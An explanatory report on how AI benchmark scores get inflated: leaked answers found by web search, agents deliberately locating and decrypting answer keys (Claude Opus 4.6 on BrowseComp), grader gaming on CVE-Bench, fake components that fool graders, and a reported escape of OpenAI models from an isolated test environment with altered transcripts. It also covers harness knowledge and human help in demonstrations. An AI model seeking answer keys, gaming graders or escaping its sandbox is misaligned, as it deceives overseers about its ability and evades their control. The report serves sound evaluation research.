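In the rerun, blocking the site also lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the contaminated GPQA questions, which suggests that the leak had helped it. The earlier comparison between contaminated questions and the rest was misleading. The agents did no better on the contaminated ones, but the questions that led Sonar Deep Research to the leaked copy may have been harder.

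Blocking a single site is not enough. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA already restrict access to their files on Hugging Face, but the agents found copies that other people had uploaded. Some of those people had removed the *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter a test out of their training data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained only the question, and pages that contained the question and its answer. Only pages with the answer helped the agents consistently. Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research found such pages for about 24 percent of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, but for only 1 percent in MedXpertQA, a newer medical test.

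Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 percent. The 4 percent figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found explicit answers to only three of them, which could add at most 2 points. The rest would have to come from weaker leaks or from differences in difficulty between the groups of questions the researchers compared.

Even frequent leaks may raise a score only slightly if the model already knows the material. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the medical exam MedQA. It scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without. Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers on the same questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78 percent on a test written from PubMed articles.

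Forecasting tests can also leak answers through web search. Testers ask about past events and use a search engine's date filter to try to hide everything published afterwards. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, reports that the filtered results still revealed the answer to 41 percent of questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. A model had a Brier score of 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with leak-free pages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25, barely worse than the model's score without leaks.

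### Recognizing the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its makers published the answers only in encrypted form, so that an agent would not come across them. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted them.

The model took the test in a setup with several agents working together. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the answers to 11 of the problems came from benchmark materials. Nine of these were ordinary leaks, for example from papers that quoted a question. In the other two, the model started with a normal search, inferred from the oddly specific question that it might be taking a test, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder reports that when the model's tools could not open the first copy of the encrypted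 file, it found another on Hugging Face. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that one of the two runs used 40.5 million tokens.

The leaks had little effect on the score. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved 8, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic also flagged 11 problems for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 5 of them without the leaks, and its score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. That a model recognized the test matters more than these small changes, because it means a model can go looking for an answer key, not just come across one by accident.

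### What CAISI found in its transcripts

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI had searched its old test transcripts for such behavior. Several AI reviewers read each transcript together with its score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that something improper had happened, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which the agent had succeeded.

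On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, agents found the solution online in 0.3 percent of runs. GPT-5 accounted for three of these and o3 for one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code twice, which came to 0.1 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4 viewed later versions in the code history, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. Grader gaming was more common on CVE-Bench, where 4.8 percent of runs succeeded by crashing a server in a generic way instead of using the intended vulnerability.

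These are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench solution, and none guessed correctly.

The percentages are also a poor guide to current models. CAISI's agents had internet access on SWE-bench Verified but rarely used it to find fixes, whereas Opus 4.8 used it for this in most of its runs on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks and prompts differed, but Cursor's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 suggests that much of the change came from the models.

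### Why each run needs its own check

Acquired contamination, in which a model obtains answers during a test, depends on what that model does in a particular harness on a particular run, whereas any training on the test happens beforehand. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers cannot certify in advance that its scores will be free of acquired contamination.

In Cursor's runs, Opus 4.8 retrieved most of its successful fixes, yet Gui found no clear attempt to do so in 60 runs. Gui's agents could read code but not change it, and they worked on different tasks. The prompt matters too, since Jain found more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. The number of agents may also matter. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 used leaked material on 0.87 percent of problems when several agents worked together and 0.24 percent when one worked alone.

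The environment can also change. People upload new copies of a test, and website owners take old ones down. Even after a benchmark's makers fix a leak, some testers will still use the old files, as Cursor did when it measured the leak in SWE-bench Pro's code histories.

### Comparing the checks

Cleaning the test environment removes answers only from the places the tester thought to clean. CAISI found from its transcripts that agents could open a configuration file containing a Cybench solution.

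Network isolation blocks the whole web if it has no exceptions. Cursor's exception for package suppliers still let an agent install a newer version of the software and read its code, as o3 had done in CAISI's tests. Dan and colleagues allowed a connection only to the model. Some agents that could not download a component they needed then built a fake one, which passed when the grader ran in the agent's environment but failed in a clean copy. Isolation also changes the capability claim, because an offline score does not measure how well an agent uses the web, which may be part of the job it is sold for.

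Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, and one incident is little evidence of how often this happens. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so to know whether isolation held, testers need monitoring that the agent cannot reach.

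Telling agents not to look for existing solutions is easy and works surprisingly well. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that such an instruction drastically reduced copying by three open models and hardly affected their ability to solve problems. But the instruction works only if the system under test obeys it, and the study recommends it only as an addition to isolation.

Transcript review can catch ways of getting answers that nobody anticipated. CAISI found that it works better when the reviewers have the intended solution. Reviewers still make mistakes. The AI judges in *Shortcutting the Fix* agreed with people 87.8 percent of the time, and Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83 percent of the answer leaks that people had identified on one test. Outsiders often cannot review commercial agents properly because the companies show only the final report and a list of pages visited.

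A transcript can show that an agent found the answer, but only a rerun with the channel closed can show whether it would have succeeded without it. Marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's flagged problems as wrong would have lowered its score by 0.87 points, more than three times the correction Anthropic made after rerunning them. The tester should rerun the failures as well as the passes, several times each if possible, so that ordinary variation between runs does not look like the effect of a leak.

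## Task knowledge built into the harness

Blocking the internet and deleting a project's later history don't remove help that the builders wrote into the agent's software, or harness. Livestreams of language models playing the Pokémon video games showed this clearly. In 2025 the developer Joel Zhang streamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which it eventually finished. Zhang's harness gave the model pictures of the screen and data from the game's memory, identified the squares it could walk on, and kept a map of the places it had visited.

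Finding the way through a cave is hard for a model that has only a small, crowded picture. The stream was therefore poor evidence of how well Gemini could see and navigate, but reasonable evidence that it could pursue one goal for hundreds of hours.

Later runs did not use the maps. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system, which Zhang also worked on, that started Pokémon Red and Emerald with an empty memory and no hand-crafted tools. It wrote its own notes and small programs as it played, and reached the early to middle stages of both games about as efficiently as a hand-crafted harness did.

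These runs don't show how much the maps helped, because the models changed along with the harnesses. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same game with and without the map. Even without the map, a model keeps what it learned in training. FireRed is a 2004 remake of a 1996 game, and fans have posted walkthroughs of both, so a model may well have read which way to turn in each cave. OpenAI's example of a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2 is less affected by this problem because the game came out after Sol's knowledge cutoff, although the sequel presumably shares much with the original.

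### What a harness supplies

Every part of a harness can be general or can carry knowledge of the task.

| Part | General version | Version with task knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." | Which opponent to fight first, and how |
| View of the game | A screenshot | A map that marks walkable squares |
| Tools | A way to run code | A route finder written for this game |
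| Memory | An empty notebook | Notes from earlier runs of the same game |
| Checking loop | Compare each prediction with what happened | Warn of positions the builders know are dead ends |
| Strategy | Leave the choice of move to the model | Click small, rare-colored shapes first |

The rule about small, rare-colored shapes comes from Reki, a competition entry described in ARC Prize's (2026) announcement of its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3. Reki uses the rule to choose exploratory clicks. The rule mentions no particular game, but whoever wrote it knew a good deal about what buttons look like in games of this kind. It would not help an agent repair an accounting program.

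Task knowledge can also enter a harness through the choice of tools. An engineer who has seen that a test contains mazes knows to include a route finder, even if the route finder is a standard one. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that hand-picking tools can be enough to raise a score on its games without improving performance anywhere else. The games' designers also identify each game by a four-character code and keep its informal name private, because the name could hint at the goal.

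Knowledge that the agent writes for itself during a run differs from knowledge that engineers build into the harness. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote `maze_solver.py`, then programs for combat and moving patrols, and a script to check its predictions against what happened. Those files would be privileged knowledge for any claim about unfamiliar games if engineers had supplied them beforehand. Since Astra wrote them while playing, it can presumably write others for the next game. In Karten's runs on ARC-AGI-3, 62 percent of the agent's actions came from routines it had saved earlier. To tell whether a maze solver found after a run is privileged knowledge, an evaluator therefore needs to know what the files contained at the start.

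### How ARC-AGI-3 works

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. The designers left out instructions, letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go," so players have to learn each game by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

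The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 in a semi-private set, which it uses to test companies' models, and another 55 in a fully private set for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they encountered it.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median number among people who finished the level. Each level's score is the squared ratio of the baseline to the agent's count, and later levels carry more weight.

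Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent finishes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, but never finishes the fifth. It scores 1 on each of the first two levels, (20/40)² = 0.25 on each of the next two, and 0 on the last. With the level numbers as weights, its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15, or about 31.7 percent.

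If a better memory let the agent finish the third and fourth levels in 20 actions each, its score would rise to 10/15, or 66.7 percent, although it would have finished the same four levels. (An agent that beats the baseline earns a little extra on that level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed.)

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason at length, run code and simulate a hundred possible moves without lowering its score. A harness that lets the model plan in code or remember what it has tried therefore has a large effect on this test, even if it contains no information about the games.

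Karten's experiment on the public games shows how much efficiency affects the score. Two harnesses ran the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither contained the rules of any game. An agent called Hermes finished 70 levels and scored 8.25 percent, while Continual Harness finished 64 and scored 20.54 percent. On the levels they completed, Hermes averaged 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline and Continual Harness 1.48 times as many. A level finished at Hermes's average rate earns less than half a percent. Hermes finished more levels partly because Karten let it run for up to 10,000 actions but cut off Continual Harness after five times the baseline on any level.

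OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored about 48 percent.

### The Duke harness

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private set with the foundation's minimal setup. By then, a team at Duke University had built a harness that let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves, so it did not have to keep the whole record in view. With it, the model solved all three public games then available, in about as many actions as people needed.

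The foundation wanted to know whether such gains would carry over to unseen games. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, and it then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with the Duke harness. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that the performance of engineered harnesses on games their builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

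The two results don't support that conclusion very well. The builders' three games were LS20, FT09 and VC33, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to them. The 97.1 percent is therefore a very large gain on a game outside the builders' set. The zero on BP35 is hard to interpret, because the game may have been too difficult for Opus 4.6 in any harness. The results do show that the benefit varied enormously from game to game. To show that the builders had fitted the harness to their three games, the foundation would have to compare its average benefit on those three with its average benefit on the other 22, but the paper gives scores for only TR87 and BP35.

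Later results suggest that the central idea was fairly general. ARC Prize scored entries on hidden games for its first milestone prize, which went to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs. Like the Duke harness, to which ARC Prize compares it, The Duck has the model write and run Python. It ran a fairly small open model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs went on to win the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56 percent. Alexis Fox, whose team built the Duke harness, and co-authors won the best paper prize for an approach that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

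### What general memory can do

OpenAI's two memory settings, which retain private reasoning and summarize older material, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set from 13.3 percent with the official harness to 38.3 percent. Sol also produced about a sixth as much text. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

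The official harness kept a record of Sol's moves and its brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also discarded the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI measured its limit in tokens instead, but says this made little difference because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token. The published scores are for both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

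ARC Prize ran a fuller comparison when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set. Its *standard harness* is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and summaries. ARC Prize tried both at every setting for how much the model reasons:

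| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, semi-private set | Provider adapter, semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The model scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. The runs at maximum effort cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

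In the standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize reports single runs, not averages, so we can't tell from the table how much of this is chance. The differences of a point or two within the adapter column probably mean nothing.

The pattern has held for newer models. Faisal reports that in the results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter and 70.3 percent with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2 percent. Faisal does not say which set the models were tested on, but ARC Prize's policy is to test frontier models on the semi-private one.

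Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses gave Astra any information about a game. The adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from earlier in the same run, and it would do the same in any new game. OpenAI's engineers could not have tuned the adapter to the semi-private games unless those games had leaked. General memory alone can therefore produce a gap of 36 points or more, so a large gap between harnesses is not evidence of privileged knowledge.

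The foundation's replay harness, which copies human moves, also greatly raises scores on the public games but would not raise them on new ones. Gains that disappear on unseen tasks are evidence of privileged knowledge.

### The dispute over a common harness

ARC Prize wants its main results to reflect the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system built for the test. The volunteers in its testing center solved the games without a briefing or outside tools, and ARC Prize expects a future general AI to solve them with the standard harness. A common harness also lets readers compare results across companies.

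Scores can mislead when readers overlook the harness, as happened at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Both were semi-private scores, but Astra's came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a huge improvement over Sol, and it came from the model, but the further rise to 99.9 percent came mostly from the harness.

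OpenAI argues that a common harness is not neutral, because its models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning and its products retain that reasoning. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the models under conditions that users of those products never encounter, and it may handicap one company's models more than another's. The comparison with human volunteers arguably favors OpenAI here, since the volunteers did not have to forget their reasoning after each move.

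ARC Prize replies that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. Astra wrote notes in its own compact code, such as "retract10 to2" for one step of a plan. In ARC Prize's view, keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested. That is fair for comparing models, but it means that the 62.7 percent reflects skill at both playing the games and taking notes.

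Product settings also have a weakness, because a leaderboard partly measures engineering budgets if every company brings its own harness, as the technology blog Noqta points out. Noqta quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who would exclude harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that are open to every developer. OpenAI's two settings would be allowed, because anyone who pays to use the model can turn them on. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with separate labels, which seems the best answer, provided that people who repeat the scores also repeat the labels.

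Even with the standard harness, testers control only the outer layer of software. They reach a commercial model through an API, a connection to the company's servers, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the model could be using tools behind the API that testers cannot see. The adapter adds to this problem because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

According to the paper, the best ideas in outside harnesses will probably end up behind the API anyway. Its example is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers first got models to do this with special prompts, and OpenAI later built it into o1. A "bare" model's score today therefore reflects techniques that would have counted as a harness a few years ago.

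### Reading the prompts and code

A search for task knowledge starts with the harness's prompts, its code and any notes it loads at the start. ARC Prize audits the code of outside entries before it verifies them, and accepts only entries whose full solution is public.

Some signs of task knowledge are obvious, such as the code of a particular game, the coordinates of a button or a worked example taken from the test. Others look like ordinary programming. A rule that ignores shapes larger than 40 cells may be a sensible default, or somebody may have picked 40 because it worked on one level. The harness's version history can help distinguish the two. If an engineer added the rule an hour after the agent failed that level, it was probably written for that level.

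The auditor should also check whether the agent's memory was empty when the run began. An agent that saves what it learns could start its second run with a full account of the first. Karten reports running each game once, with no prior information given to the agent. Without that report, a reader could not tell whether the agent made its discoveries during the scored run or in earlier practice runs.

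Reading cannot settle how much a suspicious line contributed, and it misses knowledge that shaped the choice of parts without leaving any words behind.

### Removing parts

The auditor can then switch off one part at a time and rerun the test, which researchers call *ablation*. Reki's builders made this easy by giving individual features their own switches. Tufa Labs found that its model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. Another prize-winning entry, forge, can generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had all of those extra features turned off. A harness can therefore contain a lot of task-specific code that contributed nothing to the score.

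An auditor who removes one part at a time can miss knowledge that is present in two parts. Suppose that the instructions and a checking tool in the leap-day harness both contain the advice to look at leap years first, and the agent fixes 90 percent of date bugs. Removing either one leaves the rate at 90 percent, because the other still contains the advice. The rate falls to, say, 30 percent only when the auditor removes both. When parts contain similar information, the auditor should remove them together as well as separately.

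A lower score after a part is removed also doesn't prove that the part held task knowledge. Replacing the provider adapter with the standard harness lowers Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, even though the adapter contains nothing about the games until the model starts playing. The auditor has to consider both the size of the drop and what the part contains.

### Swapping the model

Running a different model in the same harness gives a rough idea of whether the ability comes from the model or the harness. The replay harness would score 100 percent on the public games with any model, because it already stores the moves. If a harness works almost as well with a much weaker model, the auditor should look for the solution in the harness.

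Zeng and colleagues report one such swap. Their harness scored 98.98 percent on the public set with two Claude models and 95.35 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, although a rule for rerunning weak games raised both figures. Sol had scored only 13.3 percent on that set with the standard harness. The harness evidently does not depend on one company's models. But all of these models are strong, so the swap does not show whether the harness supplies knowledge that fits these 25 games or a good general method, with the model supplying the rest.

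Testing the harness with a weak model would be more informative. Karten says that Continual Harness works best with strong frontier models, as one would expect if most of the ability comes from the model rather than the harness. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a weak model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task, as Qwen3.6-Plus probably did on some tasks in the experiment by Tian and colleagues.

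### Testing on tasks the builders never saw

The most direct test is to run the finished harness on tasks its builders did not have. The useful measure is the harness's *gain* on both old and new tasks, where gain is the model's score with that harness minus its score with a plain one.

Suppose a model in a plain harness scores 10 percent on the public games and 6 percent on hidden ones. A new harness raises its public score to 60 percent, a gain of 50 points. If its hidden score rises to 50 percent, a gain of 44 points, most of the improvement carries over to the hidden games. If its hidden score rises only to 9 percent, a gain of 3 points, the builders have probably fitted the harness to the games they knew.

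Comparing a harness's gains on the public and hidden games is safer than comparing its raw scores, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's April paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set, which fits the paper better unless Sol had some exposure to the public games. A harness might therefore score a little lower on the hidden games without any overfitting.

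Even a general harness will produce no gain on new games so hard that the model scores zero with any harness, as may have happened with BP35. The test needs enough games, at a range of difficulties, so that a few very hard ones don't decide the result.

Builders who have only the public games can't run this test themselves. Forge reports that checks on public games were not a reliable guide to the competition leaderboard. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100 percent, compared with a 30 percent baseline for the model. That is an impressive result for the whole system, but a public-set score doesn't show how much would carry over to hidden games.

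Testing on new games will not expose domain-specific overfitting, because Reki's rule about small, rare-colored shapes might help with every ARC-AGI-3 game, including new ones. To test a claim about unfamiliar problems in general, the auditor needs a different kind of task.

AVO and Continual Harness have some evidence of this kind. NVIDIA had already used AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips. In that work, AVO explored more than 500 directions and produced code up to 10.5 percent faster than a leading alternative. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA says it kept the agent and changed only the tools specific to the environment and the evaluation, so those tools are the first place to look for task knowledge.

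Karten's system played Pokémon before it was tested on ARC-AGI-3, and Karten lists three changes for the new test. The harness now rebuilds its main prompt only after something happens in the game, reviews its notes whenever the agent finishes a level or loses, and attaches a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to everything it stores in memory. None of these changes contains a rule of any game, though the second relies on the games having levels.

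Hidden tasks stay useful for this purpose only if builders learn little from them. A team can gradually fit a harness to games the team has never seen by submitting it, checking the score, adjusting one part and submitting again. ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and not to expect repeated rounds of feedback.

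## Human hints and existing solutions in one-off demonstrations

An evaluator can rerun a harness on games its builders never saw. A film, a mathematical discovery or a very large program is a single result, so the evaluator has to reconstruct how the system produced it and look for anything that a person or an earlier author contributed.

### A hint in the prompt

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a film in which Gemini seemed to follow live video of a person's hands and chat about what it saw. The person silently made three hand shapes, and Gemini remarked that they were playing rock, paper, scissors. It seemed to have recognized the game unprompted.

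According to Google's developer blog, staff had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. For this scene, they asked what the person was doing and added, "Hint: it's a game." In another scene, Gemini judged whether drawings of planets were in the right order, and staff had told it in the prompt to consider their distance from the sun. The film's description mentioned that Google had cut delays and shortened answers, but not that staff had given hints.

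Gemini named the game from three pictures and a hint, which was respectable for 2023, but the film was not evidence that it could follow live video. A dated log of everything people gave the model could have corrected that impression, and the blog provided part of one. Such a log should include the pictures as well as the words, because someone who picks three clear frames from a long recording has already done part of the task.

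### Choosing the code to inspect

The same kind of help is harder to notice when it consists only of choosing where the model looks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The researchers gave the model a project's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model rated the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate runs then focused on different files.

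AISLE, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, isolated the relevant code for some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models it tried detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. AISLE acknowledged that it had given the models the vulnerable code directly, often with a hint about what to consider.

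The small models recognized the flaw when somebody showed it to them. That ability is useful, but Mythos had to find the flaw first. Suppose a project has 20,000 functions (small, named units of code) and one of them is flawed. Pointing a model to that function gives it as much information as the answers to about 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The person who points to it has that information only because Mythos has already found the flaw.

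AISLE could fairly reply that software can choose which code to examine. If a small model is cheap enough, a harness can show it every function in turn, and nobody needs to know where the flaw is. Whether this works depends on the rate of false alarms, which can't be measured by testing only flawed code. Suppose ten of the 20,000 functions are flawed, and the model flags 90 percent of flawed functions and 5 percent of sound ones. It will report 9 real flaws and about 1,000 false ones, all of which an engineer will have to check. If it flags only 0.1 percent of sound functions, there will be about 20 false alarms, and the method becomes practical.

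A fair comparison would therefore give the small models and Mythos the same whole project, the same budget and the same short request. If that is too expensive, the tester can mix the flawed functions with many sound ones, including the repaired version of each flawed function. A model that also reports a flaw in the repaired version probably did not understand the original flaw.

Hindsight can also make a discovery look cheaper than it was. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but as Anthropic pointed out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

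### A compiler with another compiler to check it

Large software projects raise a similar problem, because somebody has often written the same kind of program before. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access had written a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can execute. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 and could build the operating system Linux.

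The agents had access to GCC, an established compiler that does the same job. When they got stuck on Linux, Carlini's harness compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the cause was among the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could divide up the search for it. Existing test suites also specified what a correct compiler should do, and the model's training data presumably included the code of several compilers.

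Carlini disclosed GCC's part, so readers can take that help into account. The project is good evidence that agents can rebuild a complicated program when they can check their work against a working equivalent. It is much weaker evidence that they could write an equally large program that has no existing equivalent. An evaluator could measure part of the difference by rerunning the project without GCC, but removing what the model learned from other people's compilers would be far harder.

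### Solutions already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Erdős problems are the many questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on his website. Many readers took the post to mean that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs.

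Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, explained that the solutions came from the literature.

GPT-5 still did something useful by finding existing solutions to ten problems that specialists thought were open. Such solutions can be hard to find if their authors used different terminology or were working on another question. The papers count as privileged knowledge if the claim is that GPT-5 can solve unsolved problems, but not if the claim is that it can find existing solutions, since finding those papers is then the task.

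The episode came to light quickly because GPT-5 cited the papers. If a model had learned a proof in training and reproduced it without a citation, the source would have been harder to detect. Before anyone announces a discovery, specialists should therefore search for the result under other names and in neighboring fields, preferably with the help of a different AI system. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no solution exists, as Bloom's list showed.

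The 2025 mistake is also weak evidence of what AI can do now. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions that an internal OpenAI model has since solved a problem that Erdős posed in 1946. The article is mainly about a much bigger result, and the dispute over that result is whether unpublished work helped.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

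The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under these equations or can "blow up," reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean, and its correctness is not in dispute.

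According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the method in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023, Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who supervised the dissertation, had used it to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Their force was not smooth, so the result did not meet the prize problem's requirements.

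Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes the idea in general terms. Write the equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* the force. Starting from a known solution, the mathematician adds a finely rippled correction *v* to the flow, which changes the force by some amount *g*:

*N*(*u* + *v*) = *f* + *g*.

The method is to choose a fairly large *v* for which *g* is very small. Repeating this at ever finer scales makes the flow increasingly extreme near the moment of blowup while limiting the total force. The unsolved part was keeping the force smooth after infinitely many repetitions.

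Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on that part in a private collaboration. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The two accounts of what followed largely agree on the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
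| August 22 | They verify it in Lean | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI is training a new internal model from this date | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that two Millennium problems have been solved, and starts its agents on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
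| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI staff | Both |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish | Both |

### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's denial

Buckmaster's suspicion began with the word "forced." Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he knew of almost nobody else working on blowup with a smooth force. In his view, a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at that approach within days.

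Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. Buckmaster says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and that a second question about training went unanswered. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first described the human input as very small, but it emerged later in the conversation that a whole team had been involved and had tried easier problems first. Buckmaster does not accuse anyone of using the drafts, says it is unknown whether OpenAI used them, and has called for an independent investigation.

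OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its account, nobody needed to tell the agents which approach to take. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, and C and D require a disproof. OpenAI gave these versions to separate groups of agents. Because C and D both allow a smooth outside force, a group looking for a disproof would have found the idea of forcing in the problem statement.

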